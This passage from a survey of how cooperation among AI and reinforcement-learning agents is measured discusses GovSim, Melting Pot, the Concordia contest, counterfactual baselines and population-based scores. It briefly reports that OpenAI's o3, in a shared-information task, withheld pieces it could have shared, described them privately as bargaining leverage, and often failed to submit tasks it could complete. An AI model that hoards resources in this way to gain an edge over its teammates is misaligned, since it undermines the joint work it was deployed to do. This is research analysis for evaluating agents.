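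Wei and colleagues call an agent that leaves the cleaning to its partner a free rider. That label is misleading for the pairs that learned from average reward. An apple was worth the same to both agents whoever picked it, so the agent that never cleaned had no selfish reason to avoid the work. The pair probably settled into a division of labour and never discovered a better one. An uneven split, like Guo and colleagues' count of effective cleaners, is therefore weak evidence about motives unless the tester also knows what each agent stood to gain.

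### Recovering from a shock

All these scores summarise a whole episode, so they can miss how a group responds when something goes wrong. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in an orchard of six trees. If anyone took the last apple from a tree, the tree disappeared. Each group shared the orchard with a program that constantly overharvested, and the researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per episode. Only some groups could communicate.

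Cooperative resilience is a group's ability to maintain its collective welfare through such disruptions. The researchers tracked four indicators: the number of apples, the number of trees, equality, and how often agents got to eat. They divided each indicator by its level in a baseline without disruption. Suppose a shock comes at time $t_d$, indicator $k$ reaches its lowest point after a further $\Delta t_f$ steps, and $\Delta t_r$ steps then remain. If the average ratio to the baseline is $F_k$ during the decline and $R_k$ afterwards, the indicator's score is

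$$\rho_k = \frac{t_d + F_k\,\Delta t_f + R_k\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

The paper defines $F_k$ and $R_k$ as integrals, but they must be averages for an undisturbed group to get the intended score of 1. For example, in a 250-step episode, a shock at step 50 might reduce the number of apples until step 100. If the group averages 60% of the baseline number during the decline and 80% afterwards, its score is $(50 + 0.6 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 150)/250 = 0.8$.

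The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which gives extra weight to the lowest one. If three indicators score 1 and the fourth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.5 and the ordinary average is 0.8. A group therefore can't easily make up for losing its trees by sharing the last apples fairly.

People were more resilient than the GPT-4 agents, with or without communication. Talking helped the people a little and the GPT-4 agents much more, but the agents still tended to use up all the apples by the end. Equality was similar in all groups, so it would not have revealed the difference in resilience. It was slightly lower in groups that communicated, probably because they protected the orchard by keeping the greedy program away from the apples.

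The resilience score mixes a group's ability to recover with how well it manages in ordinary times, because the researchers compared every group with one shared baseline instead of its own undisturbed performance. A group that always has half as many apples as the baseline gets a low score even if the shocks don't affect it at all. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and it had to play from written descriptions of the orchard, while the people could see it on a screen.

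## Comparing an agent with a selfish counterfactual

Group scores don't show what each agent contributed. To measure one agent's contribution, a tester can compare how well the other agents do with how well they would have done if a self-interested agent had replaced it. By this measure, an agent cooperates to the extent that the others do better with it than with the selfish agent.

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) propose a measure of this kind for Markov games. It compares the outcomes an agent causes with those a self-interested agent would have caused in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave. The tester sets limits of time and space on the comparison. They applied the measure to many kinds of behaviour in social dilemmas and predator-prey games.

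The calculation holds the other agents' policies fixed. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) explains, an agent in a Markov game has no single best policy, because its best policy depends on what the others do. Fixing the others' policies makes those agents part of the environment. The game then becomes a Markov decision process, a planning problem for one agent, which has a best solution.

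A simple formula for the idea is

$$C_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\left[V_j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - V_j(\pi_i^{*}, \pi_{-i})\right], \qquad \pi_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_i(\pi, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi_{-i}$ the other agents' policies, $V_j$ agent $j$'s expected total reward, and $\pi_i^{*}$ the policy of a selfish planner, which earns agent $i$ as much as possible. The tester still needs a common unit for adding up the others' payoffs. But unlike with Turner's definition, there is no need to choose a cooperative plan as the baseline.

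### A selfish planner at the lake

Suppose the other four fishers always ask for 10 tons each, and the fifth knows that fishing ends after month twelve. A selfish planner in the fifth fisher's position takes 10 tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the last. Taking an extra ton earlier would leave two tons fewer the next month, and the planner would bear the whole loss because the others would still take their 10 each. In the last month it has no reason to leave any fish, so it takes everything except the others' 40 tons. It lands 170 tons over the year, compared with 120 if it took 10 every month.

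For the first eleven months, the planner's catches match those of a perfectly cooperative fisher, so restraint before month twelve is not evidence of cooperation in this lake.

Even a fisher that takes only ten tons in month twelve scores zero, because the others land 480 tons between them either way. The result changes if leftover fish have value, or if the others are greedier:

| The other four fishers | Selfish planner's catches | Others' total with the planner | Others' total with a ten-ton fisher | Ten-ton fisher's score |
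|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 10 tons each | 10 a month, then 60 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| The same, but each fisher also owns a fifth of the regrown stock at the end | 10 a month, then 60 | 480 | 560 | 80 |
| Ask for 12 tons each | 2 a month, then 52 | 576 | 138 | −438 |

In the third case, the selfish planner takes only two tons a month, to keep the lake full for its big catch at the end. A fisher that insists on an equal share of the sustainable catch lets the lake run out of fish in month three and gets a very poor score. The measure treats the other four's overfishing as a fact about the lake that the fifth fisher should have allowed for, though many people would say the other four were at fault.

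The planner's behaviour also depends on the information it has about the end date. If there is a one-in-six chance that fishing will stop after each month, a planner that takes ten tons a month can expect 60 tons in total. If the chance is higher, it does better by taking 60 tons straight away. Holding back then lowers the fisher's own expected catch and benefits the others, so it does count as cooperation.

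Individual scores don't add up to the group's achievement. If all five fishers take ten tons a month, each scores zero, yet together they land 600 tons. Five selfish planners who expected one another to be selfish would empty the lake in the first month and land only 100 tons. The collusion index avoids this by using a baseline in which all the sellers act selfishly at once, but it then measures the group rather than the individual.

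Reciprocity causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the partner in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A selfish planner cooperates nine times and defects in the last round, which leaves the partner with 27 points. An agent that always cooperates leaves the partner with 30, so the agent scores 3. If the partner instead cooperates unconditionally, the planner always defects and leaves it with nothing, so the same agent scores 30 for the same ten moves. It's reasonable to give more credit for being kind to someone who can't retaliate, but the score then describes an agent together with its partners.

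An agent can also score well through incompetence. Suppose a seller with costs of 60 would accept any price from 61 upwards. A selfish planner that knows this pays 61. If a buyer's agent misjudges the seller and pays 65, the seller is 4 better off than with the planner, so the agent appears slightly cooperative. A fairer baseline would be a selfish agent with the same information and skill as the agent being tested, but then the tester has to work out what the agent knew and could do.

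### Counting what a partner gains

An agent can also be compared with a cooperative policy instead of a selfish one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an agent that tracks how much its partner gains by departing from a cooperative policy. They wanted a version of tit-for-tat for games whose actions aren't labelled as cooperation or defection, where the agent has to measure its partner's cooperation before it can copy it.

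Before play, the agent learns one pair of policies that maximises the two players' combined reward and another pair that is selfish. During play, it looks at each action $a$ that the partner takes in state $s$ and calculates a debit,

$$D = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a^C).$$

Here $a^C$ is the action the cooperative policy prescribes, and $Q(s,a)$ is the partner's expected reward if it takes action $a$ now and both players follow the cooperative policies afterward. To estimate the debit, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the prescribed one, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward. When the debits add up to more than a set threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

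If the fifth fisher takes 20 tons from a full lake, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month. With several months left, the cooperative policy is then for everyone to take six tons, which refills the lake. The fisher catches 26 tons over the two months instead of 20, so its debit is 6.

The debit depends on value, not on whether the partner's action matches the prescribed one. A partner that cooperates in a different but equally good way therefore has an expected debit of zero. In a game called Coins, each player earns a point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two agents using the debit method averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested agents that switched to permanent defection as soon as a partner's action differed from the prescribed one. These agents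 averaged 2 points, the same as two defectors, because even harmless differences triggered the switch.

Because the debit counts only the partner's own gain, a partner's mistakes can hide its offences. Suppose the fisher with a debit of 6 later forgets to fish for a month while the lake is full. It loses ten tons, and nobody else gains, because the lake can't hold more than 100. The debit falls to −4, even though the fisher's double catch left the others 16 tons worse off. Pure spite, which harms the partner as well as its victim, would also lower the debit. Conversely, a player who takes a coin of the wrong colour by accident incurs the same debit as one who takes it on purpose.

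Bad luck is less of a problem, because the agent averages over many simulated futures instead of waiting to see what happens. But the simulations take a lot of computation, and the method is sensitive to errors in their estimates. If the estimates are too high by 0.02 points per step, a partner that never defected accumulates a debit of 10 points over 500 steps.

### When the partner's actions are hidden

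The debit method doesn't work if the agent can't see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduces an agent for such cases that considers only its own rewards, and tests it in a fishing game. Two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so players cooperate by letting young fish pass.

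The agent cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold, and otherwise plays selfishly. To set the threshold for each moment of the game, it simulates many games in advance and calculates

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,R_{CC} + \alpha\,R_{CD}.$$

$R_{CC}$ is a low percentile of what a cooperator has earned by that moment with a cooperative partner, and $R_{CD}$ is the average it has earned with a defector. If the tenth percentile is 100 points, the average with a defector is 60, and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the threshold is 98 points. With nearly one in ten cooperative partners, the agent will have earned less than this by that moment, because few fish appeared or the agent itself fished badly. A lower threshold would reduce these false alarms but take longer to detect defectors.

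A defector can also escape detection by luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains one point and the opponent loses two, so the players' combined total is highest if neither ever scores. In a risky version, the opponent has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points. The average loss is the same, but a defector who scores ten points has about a one in three chance of causing no loss.

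In the ordinary version, an agent using the reward method was 4.6 points worse off against a defector than another defector would have been. The gap was similar for the debit method, at 5.2 points. In the risky version, the gap grew to 12.2 points for the reward method but was only 3.1 for the debit method, which doesn't have to wait for the losses to occur.

The same difference arises when one person divides money by choosing which of two dice to roll, one that usually gives an equal split and one that usually doesn't. A judge who looks only at rewards will condemn someone who chose the first die but rolled an unequal split. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that people also judge such choices largely by their outcome.

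Over a long enough game, the reward method is guaranteed to settle into mutual cooperation with a cooperative partner, provided that long-run average rewards don't depend on where the game starts. GovSim violates that condition because the lake's fish stock can collapse permanently, even if everyone cooperates afterwards.

### Changing the cost of helping

Another way to learn about an agent's motives is to change how much it loses by helping. A selfish agent helps only while it gains from doing so, whereas one that cares about others should keep helping for longer. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, copies of a model needed pieces of information from one another and lost nothing by sharing them. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four of the 100 pieces in circulation. The ceiling was about 204 tasks over 20 rounds, the number completed by a program that promptly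 requested, shared and submitted everything.

A selfish counterfactual gives no clear answer here, because a selfish planner has no reason to share or withhold if the others' behaviour doesn't depend on its choice. An agent that answers every request gets credit for all the tasks it makes possible if the tester assumes the planner would withhold, but scores zero if the tester assumes it would share. In the second case, an agent that withholds gets a negative score.

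Yadav and colleagues instead used the two conditions described earlier, in which a program either made or answered all the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, reached 99% of the ceiling with automated requests and 89% with automated answers, so it was both willing and able to cooperate.

OpenAI's o3 did poorly with automated requests, partly because it withheld pieces and partly because its copies often didn't submit tasks they could complete. When they had all four pieces for a task, they submitted it only 43% of the time, compared with 61% for o3-mini and 70% for GPT-5-mini. All three models submitted almost everything when the answers were automated, so they knew how to do it. The automated-request condition was meant to isolate willingness to share, but it also measured whether the copies submitted tasks once they had the pieces.

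Yadav and colleagues then made helping profitable by paying $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earned. With this bonus, o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34. GPT-4.1-mini went from 12 to 14, as expected if it mainly lacked skill. GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret. The bonus raised its output by 75%, but spelling out the best procedure (asking for what it needs, sending what others ask for, and submitting at once) raised it by 99%. A model that was only unwilling to share shouldn't have needed the procedure, unless it took the procedure as a firmer order to share.

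The models may also have thought they had something to lose by helping. In its private notes, o3 often described its pieces of information as leverage for bargaining. When the researchers hid how much the other copies had earned, along with the models' own earlier notes and some system messages, o3's output rose by 22% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%. If some models wanted to earn more than the others, sharing would have worked against that goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly argues that testers can't predict real-world behaviour from an experiment unless they understand what caused the cooperation or defection in it.

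A fuller experiment would also charge agents for each piece they share. Four pieces make a task worth $10,000, so if each deserves equal credit, a piece is worth $2,500 to the group. An agent that cared only about the group's total would share whenever the charge was below $2,500. An agent that stopped sharing once the charge reached $500 would be valuing a dollar earned by the others at about 20 cents of its own.

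Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, did vary widely how much an agent gives up by helping. Their simulated agents gather fruit. A tall agent can pick and eat any fruit. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and often fails to pick fruit from shrubs. The tall agent can't tell the colours apart, so it has to learn from the short agent's attempts which fruit to fetch. The researchers counted an act of help whenever the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

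To make helping a greater sacrifice, they put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red. The wider the desert, the longer the tall agent had to go without eating to help. They trained three tall agents, each with a penalty for earning more than the short one, equal to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 times the gap in recent earnings. As the desert widened, the agent with the largest penalty continued to help the most. The agent with the middle penalty helped less, and the one with the smallest stopped as soon as the sacrifice grew.

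This order matches the levels of concern for others that the researchers had built into the agents. That is encouraging for the method, though they tested only one agent at each level. But an agent may ignore costs because it is inflexible in everything it does. Mao and colleagues therefore require a second test, which must show that the agent responds to the cost of a morally neutral behaviour. They hadn't run that test, so they drew no conclusion about their agents' morality. They also thought these agents would probably behave the same way if the short agent weren't there.

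### Whether one agent made another's success possible

Some teams succeed because one capable agent does all the work while its partner stands aside. A tester can detect this by checking whether the agents' actions depend on each other. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and another then picks it up and adds it to the soup, the first cook's action created a condition that the second cook's action required. The tester can count these links to see how much each agent relied on the other.

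This method needs no rewards and no selfish planner, but it doesn't show whether a link made a difference, since the second cook might have fetched an onion just as quickly alone. It also misses restraint, because a fisher who helps the others by not acting creates no link of this kind.

People seem to consider both difference and intention when they judge help. In experiments by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, participants watched a red figure try to reach a star before time ran out, while a blue figure moved boxes into or out of its way. Some participants judged what blue intended, others how likely red would have been to succeed without blue, and others how responsible blue was for the result. Wu and colleagues modelled responsibility as

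$$\text{Responsibility} = \alpha + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Intention} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Counterfactual}.$$

The intention term estimates whether blue was trying to help or hinder, based on its moves. For the counterfactual term, a program removes blue, simulates red's journey many times with some randomness, and calculates how often the result changes. The two terms together fitted people's judgements better than either did alone. For example, when blue moved a box and red succeeded, participants gave blue less responsibility if red could have reached the star anyway. They also gave blue little responsibility for a success it had tried to prevent.

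The baseline here is a world without the helper, not one with a selfish agent in its place, and the two baselines can give different results. The buyer's agent that pays 65 leaves the seller 5 better off than with no buyer, but only 4 better off than with a selfish one. If the agent had bargained the seller down to 61, it would still have helped compared with no buyer, but not compared with a selfish one. Absence is the more natural baseline for a bystander who could walk past. In a market, selfish buyers also benefit sellers, so using absence as the baseline would make almost every purchase count as help.

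### Without a simulator

Most of these methods require rerunning events with something changed. This is possible in GovSim, where every fisher is a language model that the tester controls. The tester can restart a game from a saved point with a different fifth fisher, and can repeat this many times to account for variation in the models' answers.

Even there, nobody can calculate the selfish planner's best policy once the fishers start talking, because it could say too many things. The tester can instead tell a copy of the model to be selfish, as Guo and colleagues did to create defectors, and use that copy as the baseline. The baseline then depends on the wording of the instruction and on how good the model is at being selfish. If the copy is poor at exploiting the others, they do better beside it than they would beside a competent selfish agent, and the agent under test looks less cooperative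 than it is.

When a purchasing agent negotiates on the open internet, a tester can't rerun the negotiation with a more selfish buyer, because the real seller won't negotiate the same deal again from the beginning. The tester can build a simulated seller, but the real seller's policy is private, so the tester doesn't know how it would have responded to the more selfish buyer. Records of past deals aren't enough to determine this either, because selfish and generous agents may have dealt with different sellers.

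A randomised trial is the best substitute. The buyer's firm could assign each new deal at random to its usual agent or to a selfish one, and compare how much the sellers gain under each. The firm would have to know or estimate the sellers' costs. It would also need many deals if the sellers' gains vary widely between deals. The trial would measure the usual agent's average effect on sellers, but it couldn't show whether the agent cooperated in any particular deal.

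## Testing one agent with many partners and scenarios

Even a well-run trial of a purchasing agent measures its effect only on the sellers it met. The result could differ with other sellers, because an agent's behaviour and earnings both depend on its partners.

In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that always defects earns 40 points with a partner that always cooperates, while an agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 30. With a partner that plays tit-for-tat, the tit-for-tat agent still earns 30, but the defector earns only 13 because it exploits its partner once and then gets one point a round.

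| Partners | Tit-for-tat's average | Constant defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% unconditional cooperators, 20% tit-for-tat | 30 | 34.6 |
| 20% unconditional cooperators, 80% tit-for-tat | 30 | 18.4 |

The defector ranks first whenever more than 63% of the partners cooperate unconditionally.

Counting cooperative moves instead of points doesn't solve the problem. In a ten-round game, an agent that cooperates in seven rounds whatever its partner does has a cooperation rate of 70%. Tit-for-tat's rate is 100% with unconditional cooperators and 10% with constant defectors, so either agent can look more cooperative, depending on the partner.

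### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds built to vary an agent's partners systematically. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into two parts. The substrate is the physical world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is the group of partners the tester has chosen. Together they form a scenario, and the agents being tested in it are called focal agents.

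Developers can train focal agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents first meet the background population in the test. An agent that has only learned to get along with its training partners should therefore do badly. Du and colleagues say that to do well with strangers, an agent has to cooperate with partners that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit it.

New partners take much less work to make than new worlds. Leibo's team trained them by rewarding particular events, then combined the resulting behaviours with short programs. In the river game Cleanup, for example, one partner cleans only if others are cleaning. The original suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

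The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. If $F$ is the set of $m$ focal players and $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward, the score is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

### Residents and visitors

A carmaker developing self-driving cars doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Melting Pot tests for both possibilities. In resident mode, the focal agents (the ones being tested) outnumber the background agents. This tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, the focal agents are in the minority and have to recognise and fit in with the habits of others.

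The fishery shows why a tester needs both modes. Suppose the background fishers always ask for 9 tons a month, and compare a focal agent that always asks for 10 tons with one that always asks for 14.

| Group of five | Catch over the year, ten-ton agent | Catch over the year, fourteen-ton agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor mode: one focal agent, four background fishers | 120 | 168 |
| Resident mode: four focal agents, one background fisher | 120 each | 30 each |

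As a visitor, the agent that takes 14 tons catches fish that would otherwise go to waste, and the background fishers lose nothing. But four such agents empty the lake in the third month. The best agent would take 14 tons as a visitor and 10.25 tons as a resident, so it has to notice what the others are doing.

Leibo and colleagues also test agents in a "universalization" mode, in which copies of one policy control every player. This reveals agents that depend on a fixed division of labour. If one agent has learned only to clean the river and another only to pick apples, they do well together, but a group of pickers gets no apples because nobody cleans the river.

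The 2021 results, from neural networks that learned each game from scratch, show the risk of testing agents only with their training partners. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others, which they called prosocial, on the group's average reward. In their version of the Stag Hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts with their training partners, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

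Across the whole suite, the selfish agents scored higher than the prosocial ones, but the background agents earned more, on average, when their partners were prosocial. The main score therefore ranks the two kinds of agent in the opposite order from how much they benefit others.

Agapiou and colleagues defend the focal score as clear and usable in every game, whereas the group's total reward is always zero in purely competitive games. They suggest the background agents' reward as a secondary measure. This seems to give that reward too little weight for a test of cooperation, especially since Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that teams with high focal scores often left the background agents badly off.

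### The Concordia protocol

Smith and colleagues adapted this design to language-model agents, using Concordia, a platform for simulations in ordinary prose. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The designers write a substrate with no reward function. Agents say what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens.
2. The designers sort the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. When workers face a wage cut, for example, joining the strike is cooperative and continuing to work for the wages is not.
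3. They write background strategies that resemble common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.
4. They combine substrates and background strategies so that a focal agent can reach its own goals only by finding and achieving mutual gains.
5. They run each scenario in resident or visitor mode. The score is the proportion of all the agents present that play jointly cooperative strategies.

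Smith and colleagues want a cooperative agent to resist non-cooperative strategies, keep good arrangements stable, and change its behavior only for something better. Resident mode tests resistance and stability, and visitor mode tests whether the agent adapts to a cooperative majority.

Counting agents avoids comparing the parties' welfare, but the designers made a similar judgement when they sorted the strategies. Workers who strike are cooperating with each other to put pressure on their boss. If the boss's losses count too, a strike could leave the whole group worse off, just as a cartel can. The protocol replaces explicit weights, which a critic could vary, with a judgement about whose gains matter.

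The proportion also depends on who else is present. If we simply count cooperators, a defector visiting four agents that always cooperate would score 80%, while a cooperator visiting four that always defect would score 20%. Scores are therefore comparable only between focal agents in the same scenario.

### What the contest measured and found

The 2024 Concordia Contest used a simplified form of the protocol in five environments. Game-show contestants talked before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, friends chose which pub to meet in, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders.

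In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), the organisers announced that they would rank entries by average returns, not by the proportion of agents that cooperated. A language model assigned these returns according to what had happened in each simulation. An agent's return indicates cooperation only if mutual gain is the only way to earn it. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios to meet this condition, but they also included some uncooperative partners and some opportunities to exploit irrational ones.

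In haggling, a return based on the buyer's profit would reward hard bargaining as well as the ability to reach a deal. In the earlier example, where the buyer values the goods at 100 and the seller's costs are 60, the buyer's return would be 20 at a price of 80 and 39 at a price of 61.

Twenty-five teams entered agents. They wrote only the program around the language model, which could include memory, calculations and prompts. Every agent used Gemma 2 9B, which was a small model even in 2024. Using the same small model made the contest fair and affordable, but its results are weak evidence of what agents built on current models can do.

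To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that the theoretical minimum was 0 and the maximum was 1. If a scenario's returns can range from −10 to 30, an agent that earns 7 gets 0.425. The average across agents and held-out scenarios was 0.426. This average measures where returns fell within the possible range, not how often agents cooperated, and such a score may be good or bad depending on how high a return the partners allow. Comparing an agent with another agent is more informative. Only five entries scored significantly higher than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline, and most of the others were similar to it or significantly worse.

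Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase, when they could see the scenarios, than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents were overfitted to the development scenarios, so the low final scores may not reflect the limits of what language models can do. Some entrants also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could have affected their scores.

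Smith and colleagues add that Gemma sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response, in which case a low score doesn't measure its willingness to cooperate. They used only 14 held-out scenarios, all in text.

### Elo ratings

The organisers ranked the entries by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Each agent has a rating $r$, and the system predicts that agent $A$ will beat agent $B$ with probability

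$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}.$$

An agent's rating goes up when it does better than predicted and down when it does worse. The contest's ratings ranged from 1412 to 1588. On the usual scale, the top entry should beat the bottom one in 73% of comparisons, but should beat the fourth-placed entry, rated 1564, in only 53%.

Elo avoids comparing raw scores from different scenarios, but it ignores the size of a win. Suppose agent A scores 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 in three scenarios, while B scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. A wins two of the three comparisons, even though its average is 0.37 and B's is 0.63. If the scores reflect cooperation, Elo treats a disastrous failure to cooperate the same as a narrow loss.

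After the main evaluation, the top five entries played against one another and the rational agent. MegaMind, which had been first, came last of the six with a rating of 1433. The agent cgcal rose from fourth to first. MegaMind picked whichever of several "expert" personalities seemed best against its current opponents, which may have worked less well against other strong entries. Chance may also have played a part, since Smith and colleagues warn that Elo rankings are unstable when differences are small.

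The ranking method also mattered. Smith and colleagues applied three voting rules to the same final, treating results as votes for one agent over another, and all three put MegaMind fourth and the rational agent last. Cgcal came first under every method, which makes its victory more secure, but only among those six agents.

### Inferring abilities from task demands

A single ranking doesn't show why an agent does badly. Smith and colleagues had a language model rate traits such as fairness, and they also used a statistical model called a measurement layout to infer each agent's abilities.

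The method comes from *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of an agent that fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may forget where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If it does well on other tasks that demand memory and navigation, the likely problem is its understanding of hidden objects.

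To make such inferences, the tester describes what each task demands and specifies how demands and abilities combine. If a negotiation requires both persuasion and arithmetic, a simple model is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_p - d_p)\,\sigma(\theta_a - d_a),$$

where $\theta_p$ and $\theta_a$ are the agent's abilities, $d_p$ and $d_a$ the task's demands, and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function as in the earlier model of test-taking. The two factors are multiplied because skill at arithmetic can't make up for a complete inability to persuade. Say an agent succeeds in 27% of these negotiations. If it succeeds in 90% of tasks with the same arithmetic and no persuasion, the persuasion factor must be about 0.3. In practice, a computer starts with a wide range of possible abilities and finds which ones best fit all the results. It can then predict the agent's performance on a new task.

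Many psychological tests estimate a person's ability relative to other test-takers, so an estimate can change when new people take the test. Burden and colleagues avoid this by inferring a profile from one agent's results alone. In a test of cooperation, however, the partners are part of the task. An agent that can persuade stubborn merchants may not be able to persuade suspicious ones, so the tester has to describe the demands that both the partners and the world place on the agent.

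In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, profiles of the entries showed weaknesses that the overall score did not show. Trivedi and colleagues found that the winner did worst in the prisoner's dilemma of the eight entries profiled. In the Concordia contest, the strongest entries differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These ability estimates may not measure the skills they are named after. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues tagged each of the five environments with the skills they expected it to require. All except haggling have the persuasion tag, so an agent that seems bad at persuasion may just be good at haggling. A low coordination estimate could reflect anything else that is difficult about choosing a pub, because only the pub environment has the coordination tag. Triangulation needs tasks that vary one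 demand while keeping the others fixed.

The model was about as accurate as ordinary linear regression and less accurate than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. For some agents, all three did worse than predicting the agent's average score every time. Smith and colleagues published profiles only for agents whose model explained at least 35% of the variation in new results.

### Scores in a changing population

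The choice of partners always affects the score, but a tester can make that choice explicit. *CoopEval* starts from the position that an agent's performance in games with partly conflicting interests can be measured only relative to a population. It tests six models in four social dilemmas, with every combination of models playing together. In some conditions, mechanisms such as binding contracts help the players cooperate.

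The "Mean" score is a model's average payoff across all these combinations, which amounts to assuming that the six models are equally common. The "Fitness" score allows the population to change. It assumes that users move to models that earn more, following a process called replicator dynamics. In its standard form, a model with share $x_i$ of the population has the share

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

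after one step, where $f_i$ is its average payoff in the current population and $\bar{f}$ is the average over everyone. *CoopEval* runs 1,000 steps and reports what each model would earn in the final population.

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how the two scores can give different results. Suppose half the population cooperates unconditionally, a quarter plays tit-for-tat and a quarter always defects. Defectors earn the most at first, with 25.75 points against 24.75 for tit-for-tat and 22.5 for unconditional cooperators. As defectors spread, they have fewer unconditional cooperators to exploit, and after three steps tit-for-tat earns the most. The defectors eventually die out. In the final population, the other two types earn 30 points each, and a defector would earn about 21.

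*CoopEval* found a similar reversal in a public goods game with contracts. Qwen3-30B was second-best of the six models when all were equally common, but second-worst in the final population. Averaged over the four games with contracts, Qwen scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mean (0.78 to 0.56) but lower on Fitness (0.71 to 0.80). On this scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but a plausible explanation is that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, which lowered its payoff less once models that occasionally defected, including Qwen, had become rare.

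Neither Mean nor Fitness measures cooperation directly. One version of Gemini 3 Flash had a Mean of 1.14 with contracts. In all four games, universal cooperation gives the largest possible total, so a model can earn more than 1 only if others earn less. The same version had a Fitness of 0.999, which is consistent with the nearly complete cooperation in the final population.

Fitness is not necessarily the more realistic score either, because it assumes that people choose models by their payoffs in these games and that no new model arrives. Its effect on cooperation also depends on the rules. As the population changed, its average payoff rose from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any mechanism.

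A tester can also distort the Mean score by including several copies of one model. *CoopEval* therefore reports a third score, the deviation rating, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proves is unaffected by copies. Roughly, it is the change in a player's payoff from switching to a given model when play is otherwise in equilibrium. The rating is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Ignoring copies is useful for comparing models, but it means the rating doesn't reflect how common each model is, which matters to anyone whose agent will deal with them.

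Even the size of the population can affect which agent does best. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) compares language models playing a dilemma at tables of six in populations of different sizes. In a population of six, everyone sits at the same table, so a single defector affects all the others. In a population of 30 with random seating, each of the others has only a 17% chance of sharing a table with the defector. An agent that harms itself slightly and its tablemates more can therefore do better than its rivals in the small population and worse than them in the large one.

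Someone who plans to use an agent rarely knows exactly which partners it will meet, and those partners may differ from the ones in the test. Separate results for each type of partner are therefore more useful than one average. A reader can use the four payoffs from the first example (30 and 30 for tit-for-tat, 40 and 13 for the defector) to calculate how the two agents rank for any mix of the two types of partner.

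## Judging actions, messages and reasoning from transcripts

In the Concordia contest, a language model read what happened in each simulation and decided how much every agent had earned. A tester can also skip the earnings and ask a judge directly whether an agent cooperated. This method needs only a record of what the agents did and said, so it works even when nobody can calculate payoffs or count labelled actions.

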